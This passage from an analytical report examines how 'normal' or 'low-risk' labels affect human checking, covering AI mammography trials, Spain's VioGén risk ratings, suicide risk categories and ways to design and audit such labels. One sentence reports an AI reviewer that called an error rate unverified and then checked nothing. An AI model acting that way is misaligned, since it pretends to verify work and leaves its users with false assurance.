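The workload and detection figures, including the 44% fall in the number of readings, come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The interval cancer, sensitivity and specificity figures come from the trial's final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

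Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Lancet's press text, which appeared in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. That claim is too strong, because the difference between 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other group could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial does show that the new procedure is unlikely to be much worse than the old one.

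The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra cancers in the AI group were probably tumours that would otherwise have come to light after more than two years, or never. They raise the measured sensitivity even if finding them early did the women no good. If the AI group's total were 355 cancers, as in the standard group, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77% rather than 80.5%.

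### A workflow designed to make readers relax

The Swedish researchers wanted the scores to affect how radiologists read, an aim Hernström and colleagues describe as "a beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scored scans and common among high-scored ones should be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall women with high scores. Eisemann and colleagues similarly suggest that the German tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. In the terms of the earlier experiments, both programmes deliberately raised the threshold for scans labelled safe.

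The scores justified a large difference. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, give figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

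Lång and colleagues conclude that showing the scores did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not rise. But false alarms are commission errors, and a radiologist who trusted low scores too much would instead clear more women, which would lower that rate. To detect that kind of bias, the researchers would have to count missed cancers on low-scored scans.

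We cannot tell from MASAI whether individual radiologists took less care, because it changed several things at once. Most scans had one reader instead of two. Radiologists saw scores for all scans and marks on the more suspicious ones, and were told to recall women whose scans scored in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The results combine these effects, so radiologists could have become much less careful with low-scored scans while the marks on high-scored ones more than made up for it.

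Radiologists found six cancers in mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. If they had overlooked another six because the low scores reassured them, the loss would have been 0.15 per 1,000 women, about a tenth of the gain in detection from the whole procedure. The trial could not have detected a loss of that size.

The number of interval cancers isn't sensitive enough to reveal it either. If about 31% of interval cancers are visible on the earlier scan, as in the Swiss review, missing 30% more of those visible cancers would raise the total by only 9%. The trial's confidence interval extends to 18% more interval cancers, which would correspond to missing nearly 60% more visible cancers. The trial doesn't rule out such a rise, though nothing suggests that it happened.

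The researchers also did not measure reading times. Lång and colleagues estimate that the new procedure saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women, but they assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour in both groups. If radiologists read low-scored scans faster, the procedure saved more time than estimated.

A comparison like the one for PRAIM would require AI scores for the standard group, but the researchers did not run the software on those scans during the trial. They planned to store all the mammograms for later analysis, so they could still run it. They could then compare how many cancers two radiologists found in low-scored scans without the score and how many one radiologist found with it. This would limit the comparison to low-scored scans, but it would not separate the effect of the score from the effect of losing the second reader.

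*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* allows a cruder comparison, using a different AI system on old scans from Norway's programme. The 70% of scans with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. In MASAI, the 76% of scans with scores of 1 to 7 contained 2.5% of the cancers found by screening. If seeing low scores had made the Swedish radiologists very careless, the Swedish share would probably be clearly lower than Norway's. But the Swedish low-score group included only six cancers, so the comparison could miss a large effect.

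There is also no sign so far that radiologists got worse as they became used to the software. Detection with AI was 20% higher than without it among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial, though the difference between these figures could be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more because they got feedback on the women they had recalled. From that feedback, radiologists can learn how often the AI's alarms are right but almost nothing about how often its low scores are wrong. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI more over time.

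### Denmark and other programmes

The Capital Region of Denmark has used the AI system Transpara in routine screening since November 2021. The AI counts as the first reader of scans it labels low-risk, and one radiologist also reads them. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. Recalls fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, detected cancers rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and the number of readings fell by a third.

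Detection was 18% higher in the later group, and longer waits between screenings don't seem to explain the whole rise. Women in that group had waited a median of 993 days since their last screening, 18% longer than the earlier group's 845, which gave cancers more time to grow. But *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) also reports higher detection among women with similar waits. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 before the change and 9.6 after it. Detection was also higher for shorter and longer waits, though those differences could be chance.

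Vejborg, who heads the programme, also reports that by the end of 2022 radiologists had read 53,438 of the low-risk scans, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers, about one per 3,800 scans. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists had but the AI did not.

This suggests that radiologists reading a low-risk scan should spend their time comparing it with the previous image, which the AI did not have. Looking at the new image for 16 seconds mostly repeats what the AI has done. If the label leads radiologists to skip the comparison, they lose the most useful part of the check, even if their total reading time hardly changes. Vara's system does use earlier images when they are available, so a second look may add less in Germany.

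Using an AI as the first reader could affect how carefully the human second reader works. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Strasbourg with four radiologists who acted as second readers for 220 women. The first reader was either another radiologist or an AI. The odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high with the AI, after accounting for whether the first reader had been right. Telling the second readers whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

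That is some evidence that radiologists don't simply defer to AI. But they mostly corrected false alarms. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings. Many of these cancers were probably hard to see, and the published counts don't show whether the radiologists did worse after a miss by the AI than after one by a human.

Other programmes avoid labels during the first reading. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. Any scan with the highest score then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's results. This procedure prevents a low score from making the initial readers careless, but it doesn't save them any time.

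*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study, in which an AI worked live as an additional reader. This increased cancer detection and added 6% to the workload. The researchers only modelled what would happen if the AI replaced one reader on some scans. In one version, this would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine screening found. Models like this use readings that radiologists made under the old procedure, so they leave out any change in how carefully the remaining reader works once they know the AI has cleared the scan.

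Denmark's figures on interval cancers were also not yet available in February 2026, according to Vejborg's slides. Use of AI in screening is growing. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that several Swedish regions have introduced AI-supported screening, and Vara's *PRAIM* page reports that 40% of Germany's screening centres use the company's software, which processes more than 80,000 mammograms a month there.

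At that volume, Vara's software would tag about 45,000 scans a month as "normal". If the centres hid the tag on a random half of these, they would need about eight months to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the number of cancers found, and more than five years to have the same chance of detecting a fall of a fifth.

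## Police and mental health services that rate people low-risk

Police could hardly justify the kind of trial that screening centres probably could, in which a "normal" tag is hidden on a random half of scans, because a police risk rating can decide whether officers patrol outside a woman's home. Evidence on risk ratings for people therefore comes mainly from caseload statistics and records of individual deaths, and it is much weaker than the evidence from mammography. A low rating here can determine how much protection a person gets, as well as affecting how carefully someone looks at their case.

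### How VioGén rates a case

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again. The interior ministry introduced it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, checks other sources such as witnesses and police databases, and fills in a form. The form had 35 questions until the latest revision, such as whether the man had used a weapon and whether his threats had become worse in the past six months.

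A formula then turns the answers into a rating. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, describes two steps the ministry introduced in 2019. One algorithm calculates the risk of another attack. A second calculates whether the risk of a lethal attack is high, and if so, the system raises the rating by one level before the officer sees it. Experts chose how much weight each answer gets. VioGén is automated, but it does not learn from new cases.

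Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol in force since 30 June 2025, officers can raise the rating but not lower it. Each level adds compulsory protection to what the levels below it require. The table gives case numbers for 31 May 2026, from the system's official bulletin, *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

| Level | Active cases | Main protection | Next review within |
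|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,005 | Advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person | 90 days, or 60 if a court order or sentence is in force |
| Medium | 14,736 | Occasional patrols at home and work, checks that the man obeys court orders | 30 days |
| High | 1,168 | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 28 | Permanent protection for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

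Officers see the rating only after they have filled in the form, so it can't make them careless in the first interview. But they have up to 72 hours to redo the form and replace "don't know" answers with better information, and an officer who has seen a "low" rating may feel less need to do so.

### How often officers change the rating

Nearly every critic of VioGén mentions that officers accept its rating 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) both attribute this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave reporters a similar number in 2024, but nobody seems to have published a newer measurement. The figure may describe a version of the system several revisions old.

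It also doesn't show whether officers rely on the rating too much. If they rarely know anything important that the form leaves out, changing 5% of ratings could be about right. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by the ministry's own team, which measured VioGén's accuracy as an "area under the curve" of between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that, given one woman who was attacked again and one who was not, the score would be higher for the first woman 66–80% of the time. The ratings therefore contain many mistakes, which officers can correct only if they have the information to recognise them.

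Officers may also accept a low rating they don't believe. Raising a rating commits the police to compulsory patrols and more frequent reviews, and a 2024 New York Times investigation of VioGén, republished in The Star, reports that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer who doubts a "low" rating might not raise it because the unit has nobody to send. In the statistics, this would look the same as trusting the algorithm, but better training in the algorithm's limits would not solve it.

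Researchers could measure the rating's effect by giving officers the same written case files with and without it, much as Bernstein and colleagues did with X-rays. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers yet about how police and courts use the tool.

### Most deaths followed a low rating

According to the investigation in The Star, Spain had 92,000 active cases in 2024, 83% of them rated "low" or "negligible", the two lowest ratings. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed 990 women in Spain, including 247 whom police had assessed with VioGén. The other 743 had not reported the man to the police, so no rating could have affected their protection. A later ABC News report puts the number killed after assessment at 274.

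The ministry would not release the ratings of the 247 women. The reporters found ratings for 98 women in reports that a judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated low or negligible risk.

If the 2024 caseload is a fair guide to earlier years, we can compare deaths per case in the two lowest categories with deaths per case in the others:

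(55 ÷ 83) ÷ (43 ÷ 17) ≈ 0.26.

On this estimate, killings were about a quarter as common among women with the two lowest ratings as among the rest. Those two categories still contained more than half of the deaths because they contained most of the women. So the high share of deaths after low ratings doesn't by itself show that the ratings are worthless.

However, the estimate compares homicides from more than a decade with the caseload at one moment in 2024. A bigger problem is that ratings tend to fall over time if nothing happens, so the active caseload includes many women who started at a higher level. In the 2026 bulletin, 58,372 active cases have had a warning of possible lethal violence at some point since March 2019. The system gives that warning only at medium risk or above, and only 15,932 active cases are now at those levels. At least 42,440 cases must therefore have come down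 from a higher rating, which is almost half of all cases now rated low.

If only 60% of women had one of the two lowest ratings at their first assessment, and the homicide reports mostly used first assessments, the ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.26. The ratings would then barely have distinguished the women whose partners went on to kill them. But women with higher ratings received more protection, which may have prevented some deaths and so made the ratings look less informative than they were. The ratings probably help identify who is in most danger, but these figures aren't enough to establish how much.

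The risk that remains after a low rating also depends on which harm the rating is meant to rule out. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. But 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again, so a "low" rating is wrong far more often than a "normal" tag on a mammogram. "Low" means a lower risk than that of other women who have reported violence, but a judge or a victim could easily take it to mean that another attack is unlikely.

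### One death and three possible causes

In September 2016 a 26-year-old woman near Seville told police that her husband had attacked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours and recorded her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay her family 180,000 euros, as Courthouse News reported.

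According to The Star, VioGén determined that the risk was negligible. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), a legal scholar who discusses the court's judgment, writes instead that the algorithm rated the risk "low" and the officers changed the rating to the lowest level without making further inquiries. If that is right, the officers overruled the algorithm rather than deferring to it, and they did so by lowering the rating, which the current rules forbid.

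People can easily misread the algorithm's role, even in a case that went to court. At least three things can go wrong after a woman reports violence, and each needs a different remedy.

A rating may be wrong, often because the answers it is based on were wrong. Another woman told the reporters that she was repeatedly rated low because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything, and some of the officers knew her personally. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. Myhill found that in England and Wales the answers on a similar form also depended partly on which officer filled it in, especially for questions about controlling behaviour. Carelessness at this stage leads to a bad rating, but the rating can't have caused the carelessness, because officers fill in the form before the rating exists.

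A rating can also be reasonable and still precede a death, because an unlikely killing will sometimes happen.

Officers may instead stop looking once they see the rating, which is the kind of reduced care that most of the earlier experiments measured. Showing this would require evidence that the officers would have looked further without the rating. After a woman was killed near Madrid in 2022, her neighbours and staff at her children's school told reporters that police had never interviewed them. The police had rated her low-risk on the night she first reported her husband. They may have made fewer inquiries because of the rating, but they may also have been short of time or thought that her own account was enough.

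Finally, a woman may get little protection because the rules require little for her rating, even if the officer is worried about her. The BBC describes a woman in Benalmádena whom police rated medium-risk in January 2025. She died in a fire three weeks later, and police arrested her former partner. Her next review was not due for 30 days, so she could go three weeks without one even if the officers were attentive. A high rating would have required a review within a week.

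The ministry could study this last cause with data it already has. VioGén turns scores into levels at fixed cut-off points, so women just below the cut-off for "medium" should be very similar to women just above it, apart from the protection they get. If the women just below were clearly attacked again more often, the difference in protection would be the most likely reason. If both groups were attacked again equally often, raising more women from low to medium would probably achieve little. Officers raise some of the ratings, which would complicate the comparison, but it would still be far more informative than collecting more cases that ended in death.

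Records compiled only after a death leave out the tens of thousands of women with the same rating who were not attacked again. Warning signs also look more obvious to people who know what happened next. Successes are even harder to count, because most killings that protection prevents leave no record. The head of a judicial observatory told AlgorithmWatch about one exception, involving a man in Seville whom VioGén had rated high-risk. Police saw the signal from his electronic wristband moving quickly towards the victim's home and arrived in time to stop him from killing her, which they might not have done without the wristband.

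### The ministry and its auditors

The interior ministry defends VioGén mainly by pointing to a fall in repeat attacks, from 40% of cases to about 15% after 2007, according to government figures. The ministry also objects to judging the system by the ratings of women who were killed. It says that homicide is so rare that it is hard to predict, that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that the killer was sometimes a different partner.

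These objections to the homicide figures are fair. The fall in repeat attacks is less convincing, because there was no comparison group. Spain had passed a major law against partner violence in 2004, which also created specialised courts, and women may have begun to report less severe violence. VioGén also includes a shared database and regular follow-up calls, which might have reduced attacks even without ratings, so the fall doesn't show that the ratings were useful.

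In 2018 Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of technology, offered to audit the system confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas then carried out an external audit using public data and interviews with women who had been through the system. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their rating. It concludes from the 95% acceptance figure that the police are leaving decisions about protection to an algorithm.

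That conclusion is plausible, but the figure isn't enough to support it, for the reasons above. The women interviewed may also have had worse experiences than most. The ministry's head of research on gender violence, Juan José López-Ossorio, dismissed the audit because Eticas did not have VioGén's data. This is a weakness, but the ministry could have avoided it by accepting the original offer. López-Ossorio also told the BBC that an outside audit could endanger the women in the database. That is a good reason to control access strictly, but it doesn't seem to rule out letting a few researchers work with anonymised records.

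### After the lowest level disappeared

The 2025 protocol removed the lowest rating, which police called "no apreciado" (roughly "no risk detected") and English-language reports usually call "negligible". The Ministerio del Interior says the name seemed to conflict with later events, because some women given this rating suffered further attacks, which were sometimes serious. In theory, the rating meant a woman faced the same risk as the general population, but that is hard to reconcile with the 8% of these women who reported new harm. The new "low" rating means the risk faced by an average woman within a specific group of victims.

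So far the reform seems to have changed the women's labels more than their place in the ranking. In November 2024 about 85% of active cases had one of the two lowest ratings, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). In May 2026, when police had assessed 98% of active cases under the new protocol, 84.5% were rated low. In Navarre, Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy counted 791 cases with no detected risk and 781 with low risk in February 2025, together 80% of the total. Fifteen months later, 82% were rated low. If the reform had moved many women from "negligible" to "medium", the share with low ratings should have fallen.

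The longest gap between reviews is still 90 days, as it was under the old lowest level. Other changes may matter more. Police must now tell each woman her rating, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces, which addresses one of Eticas's complaints. Some complex cases also go through a period of supervision before police stop following them, and 4,721 were at this stage in May 2026.

A less reassuring word could make judges and officers more careful even if the ranking is the same. The ministry does not seem to have published rates of repeat attacks by level since the change, or any study of how people respond to the new wording, so we don't yet know whether the reform has protected anyone.

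### Checklists have the same problem

British police mostly use less automated tools. DASH is a list of questions about domestic abuse, stalking and "honour"-based violence that helps officers judge the risk. DARA, which some forces use, is also essentially a checklist. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have been developing a predictive model, but according to their *DARAT*, it is not yet used for operational decisions.

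Most repeat attacks also follow a lower rating when no algorithm is used. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics examined 16,203 domestic abuse cases in which DASH had been used and found 1,917 repeat attacks. In about nine out of ten of these, the assessment had not rated the perpetrator high-risk. This suggests that replacing VioGén with officers' judgement would not solve the problem. It doesn't show that DASH is worse, because "not high-risk" is a wider category than VioGén's two lowest levels.

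### Suicide risk categories

Mental health services have also long rated patients as at low, medium or high risk of suicide. Clinicians usually do this by judgement, sometimes with a paper scale, so the ratings are not automated safety labels. But they raise the same question of what happens when a service uses a category to decide how much care to give.

The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, a British research programme, found that clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent in more than four in five patients who died by suicide. As with VioGén, the ratings may be better than this figure suggests. If, for example, clinicians rated 95% of all patients low-risk and 80% of the deaths were in that group, patients rated low-risk would have died at about a fifth the rate of the others.

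Matthew Large and colleagues compared suicide rates between risk groups in a 2016 meta-analysis of 37 studies that followed patients over time. Over about five years, 5.5% of patients in high-risk groups died by suicide, compared with 1.0% in lower-risk groups. But about 44% of the suicides were among patients rated lower-risk.

In 2022 NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, told staff not to use risk scales or ratings of low, medium and high to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment and who should go home. Under its self-harm guideline, staff should instead ask what each person needs and what would help keep them safe. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, extends this approach across mental health services.

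The guidance goes much further than the Spanish reform, which removed one risk level and kept the rest. The main argument for it is that the categories predict too poorly to justify withholding care, so it would make sense even if a low rating didn't make clinicians less attentive.

One objection to dropping the "low risk" label is that hospitals still have to decide who gets the last free bed. Staff may make the same judgement without recording it, which would make it harder to check. Another objection is that better predictions might be useful even if the old categories were not. Seena Fazel and colleagues at Oxford developed OxMIS, an automated calculator that estimates the probability that a person with severe mental illness will die by suicide within a year.

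Suppose a service has 200 patients in the high-risk group and 800 in the lower-risk group. At Large and colleagues' rates, about 11 people in the first group and 8 in the second would die by suicide over five years. If an hour of extra care reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, it prevents 5.5 times as many deaths in the high-risk group. But a service that gives extra care only to that group would give none to 8 of the 19 people expected to die.

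Whether services should use risk categories therefore depends partly on the kind of help they are allocating. Safety plans and follow-up calls are cheap enough to offer to everyone, and a low rating is a poor reason to withhold them. Hospital beds and permanent police protection are too scarce to offer to everyone, so services will have to rank people somehow, whether or not they use the word "low".

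## How to issue and supervise AI safety ratings

An organisation that rates scans, code changes or people can choose how to word the ratings, when to show them to staff and how to check whether the ratings are right. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but often on students and with far more faults than a real workplace would have.

### Warning people about errors

Three experiments at the University of Warwick, published in 2023, tested whether warnings make people rely less on a computer's marks. People with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers, with red boxes around some suspicious areas. The boxes marked 60% of the cancers correctly, while 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. Each experiment had 40 participants. Half read that the boxes were very helpful, and half read a warning.

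In the first experiment, people were warned that those who used the boxes incorrectly were likely to miss cancers. This warning made no difference to misses or false alarms. The second warning was much blunter, telling people that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. This group missed fewer of the cancers that had a box in the wrong place (p = 0.04), raised fewer false alarms and did as well as the other group on correctly marked cancers. The third experiment repeated the blunt warning with cancers on 10% of the images instead of 50%. The warning again reduced false alarms but did not clearly reduce misses.

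Even the blunt warning did not clearly help people find cancers that had no box, the closest thing in these experiments to a false all-clear (p = 0.45 in the second experiment). With 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The warning also asked people to disregard the tool altogether, and an organisation that wants staff to do that would do better to hide the safety label.

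Milder warnings have also worked poorly elsewhere. Drivers in Marberger's simulator drove no differently after reading about a system's limits, and Lijo's AI reviewer often described the stated error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. Warnings take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they don't do much to prevent missed faults.

### Judging before seeing the label

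Another option is to show the label only after people have made their own judgement. An earlier experiment from the Warwick laboratory found that people missed fewer cancers when they examined the image before the boxes appeared than when the image and boxes appeared together.

Psychologists call designs that make people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing". In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them by asking people to choose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. One design had people decide before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy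 demanding thinking.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) ran a study closer to medical screening, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first therefore seems to reduce reliance on the AI even when relying on it would be justified.

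This approach suits alarms better than safety labels. An alarm is still useful after someone has judged an item sound, which is when the German screening software showed its alerts. A safety label is useful mainly for saving time, and it can't do that once a reader has examined the scan properly. An organisation that cares more about missed faults than about workload could show only the alarms and hide the safety labels.

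### Stating the residual risk

Reassuring labels can describe very different risks, so readers can't judge the size of a risk from the label alone. Doctors confirmed cancer in about 0.02% of the German scans tagged "normal", while 14% of Spanish women whom police rated "low" risk reported being harmed again.

People also interpret such words in unexpected ways. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues told some patients that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of their medicine, a word that in European medicine leaflets means fewer than 1 in 1,000. These patients put the chance at 18% on average. Patients who saw the figure instead put it at about 2%, which was closer but still far too high. A word like "safe" could just as easily make people worry too little.

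An organisation that publishes a number also has to choose the right one. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that identifies normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The last column below comes from the counts in that review.

| Study | X-rays with an abnormality | Software's sensitivity | All-clears that were wrong |
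|---|---|---|---|
| Visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Indian healthcare sites | 0.3% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

A Danish patient with an all-clear was about 77 times as likely to have an abnormality as an Indian patient with an all-clear, even though the Danish result had the highest sensitivity and the Indian result the lowest. This is because most of the Danish patients had an abnormality.

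An organisation that states residual risk has to measure it locally and keep the figure up to date. The label should also specify which kinds of fault it covers, because reducing one hazard leaves others in place. Finnish drivers who could see the bends more clearly, for example, still had to watch for elk. A code change might be labelled "reviewers found no security flaws in 3,000 randomly chosen changes with this rating". This wording gives people less reason to stop looking for other problems than the word "safe" does.

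Accurate figures on how reliable a label is give people what they need to decide how much to check, but some may still decide badly. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, and they still overruled it too often.

### Removing the reassuring label

Web browsers used to show a padlock next to the address of any site with an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing data sent between the browser and the site. A fraudulent shop could have a padlock too, so the padlock did not show that a site was honest.

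Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would drop its padlock icon. TechSpot reports that Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016, after research suggested that many users misunderstood it. In a 2021 survey, only 11% of people knew what the padlock meant. Encryption had also become normal. Only 14% of the million most popular sites used it in 2013, but by 2023 Chrome used it for more than 95% of the pages it loaded on Windows. Chrome Unboxed quotes Google comparing an old browser pop-up about secure connections to the "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*, which sounds when nothing is wrong.

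Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders, which Google chose partly because it does not suggest that a site is trustworthy. According to 9to5Google, Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. Users therefore lost very little information, because a page without a warning has an encrypted connection.

Marking only the exceptions works well when a safe label would apply to nearly everything. If 95% of code changes pass a check, marking the other 5% gives reviewers the same information without repeatedly reassuring them. It works less well when the label applies to about half of all items, as in German screening, because people can then save a lot of time by treating the two halves differently. Unchecked items still need their own mark.

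Google's published reasons for removing the padlock concern how people understood it. The company does not seem to have published figures on whether people took more care with their passwords afterwards. Similarly, Spain has abolished VioGén's lowest rating without showing that the new wording changed how officers behave.

### Planting known faults

To keep security screeners alert, airports use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn after each picture whether they found the weapon. This gives them practice and lets their employer measure how carefully they look.

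Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, they tried several ways to prevent this, and most failed. They succeeded with a short period of retraining in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for reporting targets even when targets became rare again.

In the example of 10,000 items, 7 of the 7,000 labelled safe are faulty. Planting 70 more faults among them would raise the share of faulty items from 0.1% to 1.1% and show how much care people take. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted faults, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That rules out a drop to 40%, but not to 70%.

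Planted faults also cause false alarms, because people come to expect more problems than there are. In the Swedish test set where half the women had cancer, radiologists without AI wanted to recall a third of the healthy women. Regular short sessions, as in Wolfe's experiment, might limit this problem better than planting faults constantly. They also keep planted faults out of live work, where someone has to remove each one before defective code reaches a customer or a clinic tries to phone a fictional patient.

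The planted faults should resemble those the system misses. For mammography, a good source would be old scans that the software tagged "normal" but on which radiologists later saw signs of cancer. Testing readers with obvious tumours would reveal little about how they deal with faint ones.

Planting faults makes sense only if the organisation wants people to check labelled items. If the remaining risk is too low to justify checking, planted faults make people waste more time on it.

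### A half-hearted review or none

If people barely look at items labelled safe, an organisation could stop asking them to review those items. Vasilev and colleagues argue that radiologists who read mostly normal X-rays are more likely to miss abnormalities, and that removing the normal ones would let them concentrate on difficult cases. A token review can also mislead patients, managers and the other reader, who may assume that someone has checked the scan properly.

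Vasilev and colleagues' review offers only thin evidence for its conclusion that such software for chest X-rays is ready for clinical use. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and Vasilev led the only large one under real conditions. According to the review's table, the software in that study flagged 260,058 X-rays with no false alarms. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, while the review gives the usual range as 1–20%. The researchers may have counted every flagged X-ray as abnormal, so the reported accuracy is hard to interpret.

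A mammography study shows the trade-off more clearly. It was led by the same researcher as the experiment with sham verdicts on chest X-rays. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an open-source AI model to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never read those the model scored below a certain risk threshold. The two columns show the results for a strict and a looser threshold.

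| | 36% left unread | 75% left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 41,127 | 85,220 |
| Cancers on those scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had originally found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed on the other scans | 129 | 66 |
| Change in missed cancers if radiologists read the other scans as before | +30 | +141 |
| Change if they also find 30% of those they had missed | −9 | +121 |
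| Change if they find all of those they had missed | −99 | +75 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

At the looser threshold, more cancers go undetected even if radiologists read the remaining scans perfectly. At the strict threshold, Bernstein and colleagues estimate no additional missed cancers, but this relies on their explicitly hypothetical assumption that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they used to miss. Radiologists would have to find 23% of these cancers (30 of 129) to keep the number missed from rising.

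That may be difficult. In the Swiss review of interval cancers, radiologists could see signs of cancer on only 31% of the earlier scans. If the same were true here, about 40 of the 129 missed cancers would be visible, and radiologists would have to find three-quarters of them. At 41 seconds per scan, leaving 41,127 scans unread would save about 470 hours, enough to spend 23 more seconds on each of the others. Nobody has tested whether an extra 23 seconds would be enough.

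The 41-second figure is the average reading time in Norway's screening programme, from Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. They estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their time reading mammograms, even with two readers per scan. Leaving 36% of scans unread would therefore save about 3% of their working time.

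Avoiding false alarms may save more time than not reading the scans. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman. At that rate, sparing 2,444 healthy women a recall would save about five times as many hours as leaving the scans unread. It would also spare the women considerable worry. But a service could get much of this benefit by having radiologists read low-risk scans with a higher threshold for recall, as the Swedish trial intended. Even if the label halved radiologists' sensitivity on the 49 cancers, they would still find about 15 of them, and would find none if they didn't read the scans.

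### Eye scans that nobody reads

A simulation with photographs of the retina shows that leaving images unread creates further problems. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three eye specialists had already read each one without AI. In the simulation, no human reviewed the images that the AI judged negative. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

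| Disease | Images a specialist still has to read | Sensitivity with specialists reading everything | Sensitivity with AI-negative images unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
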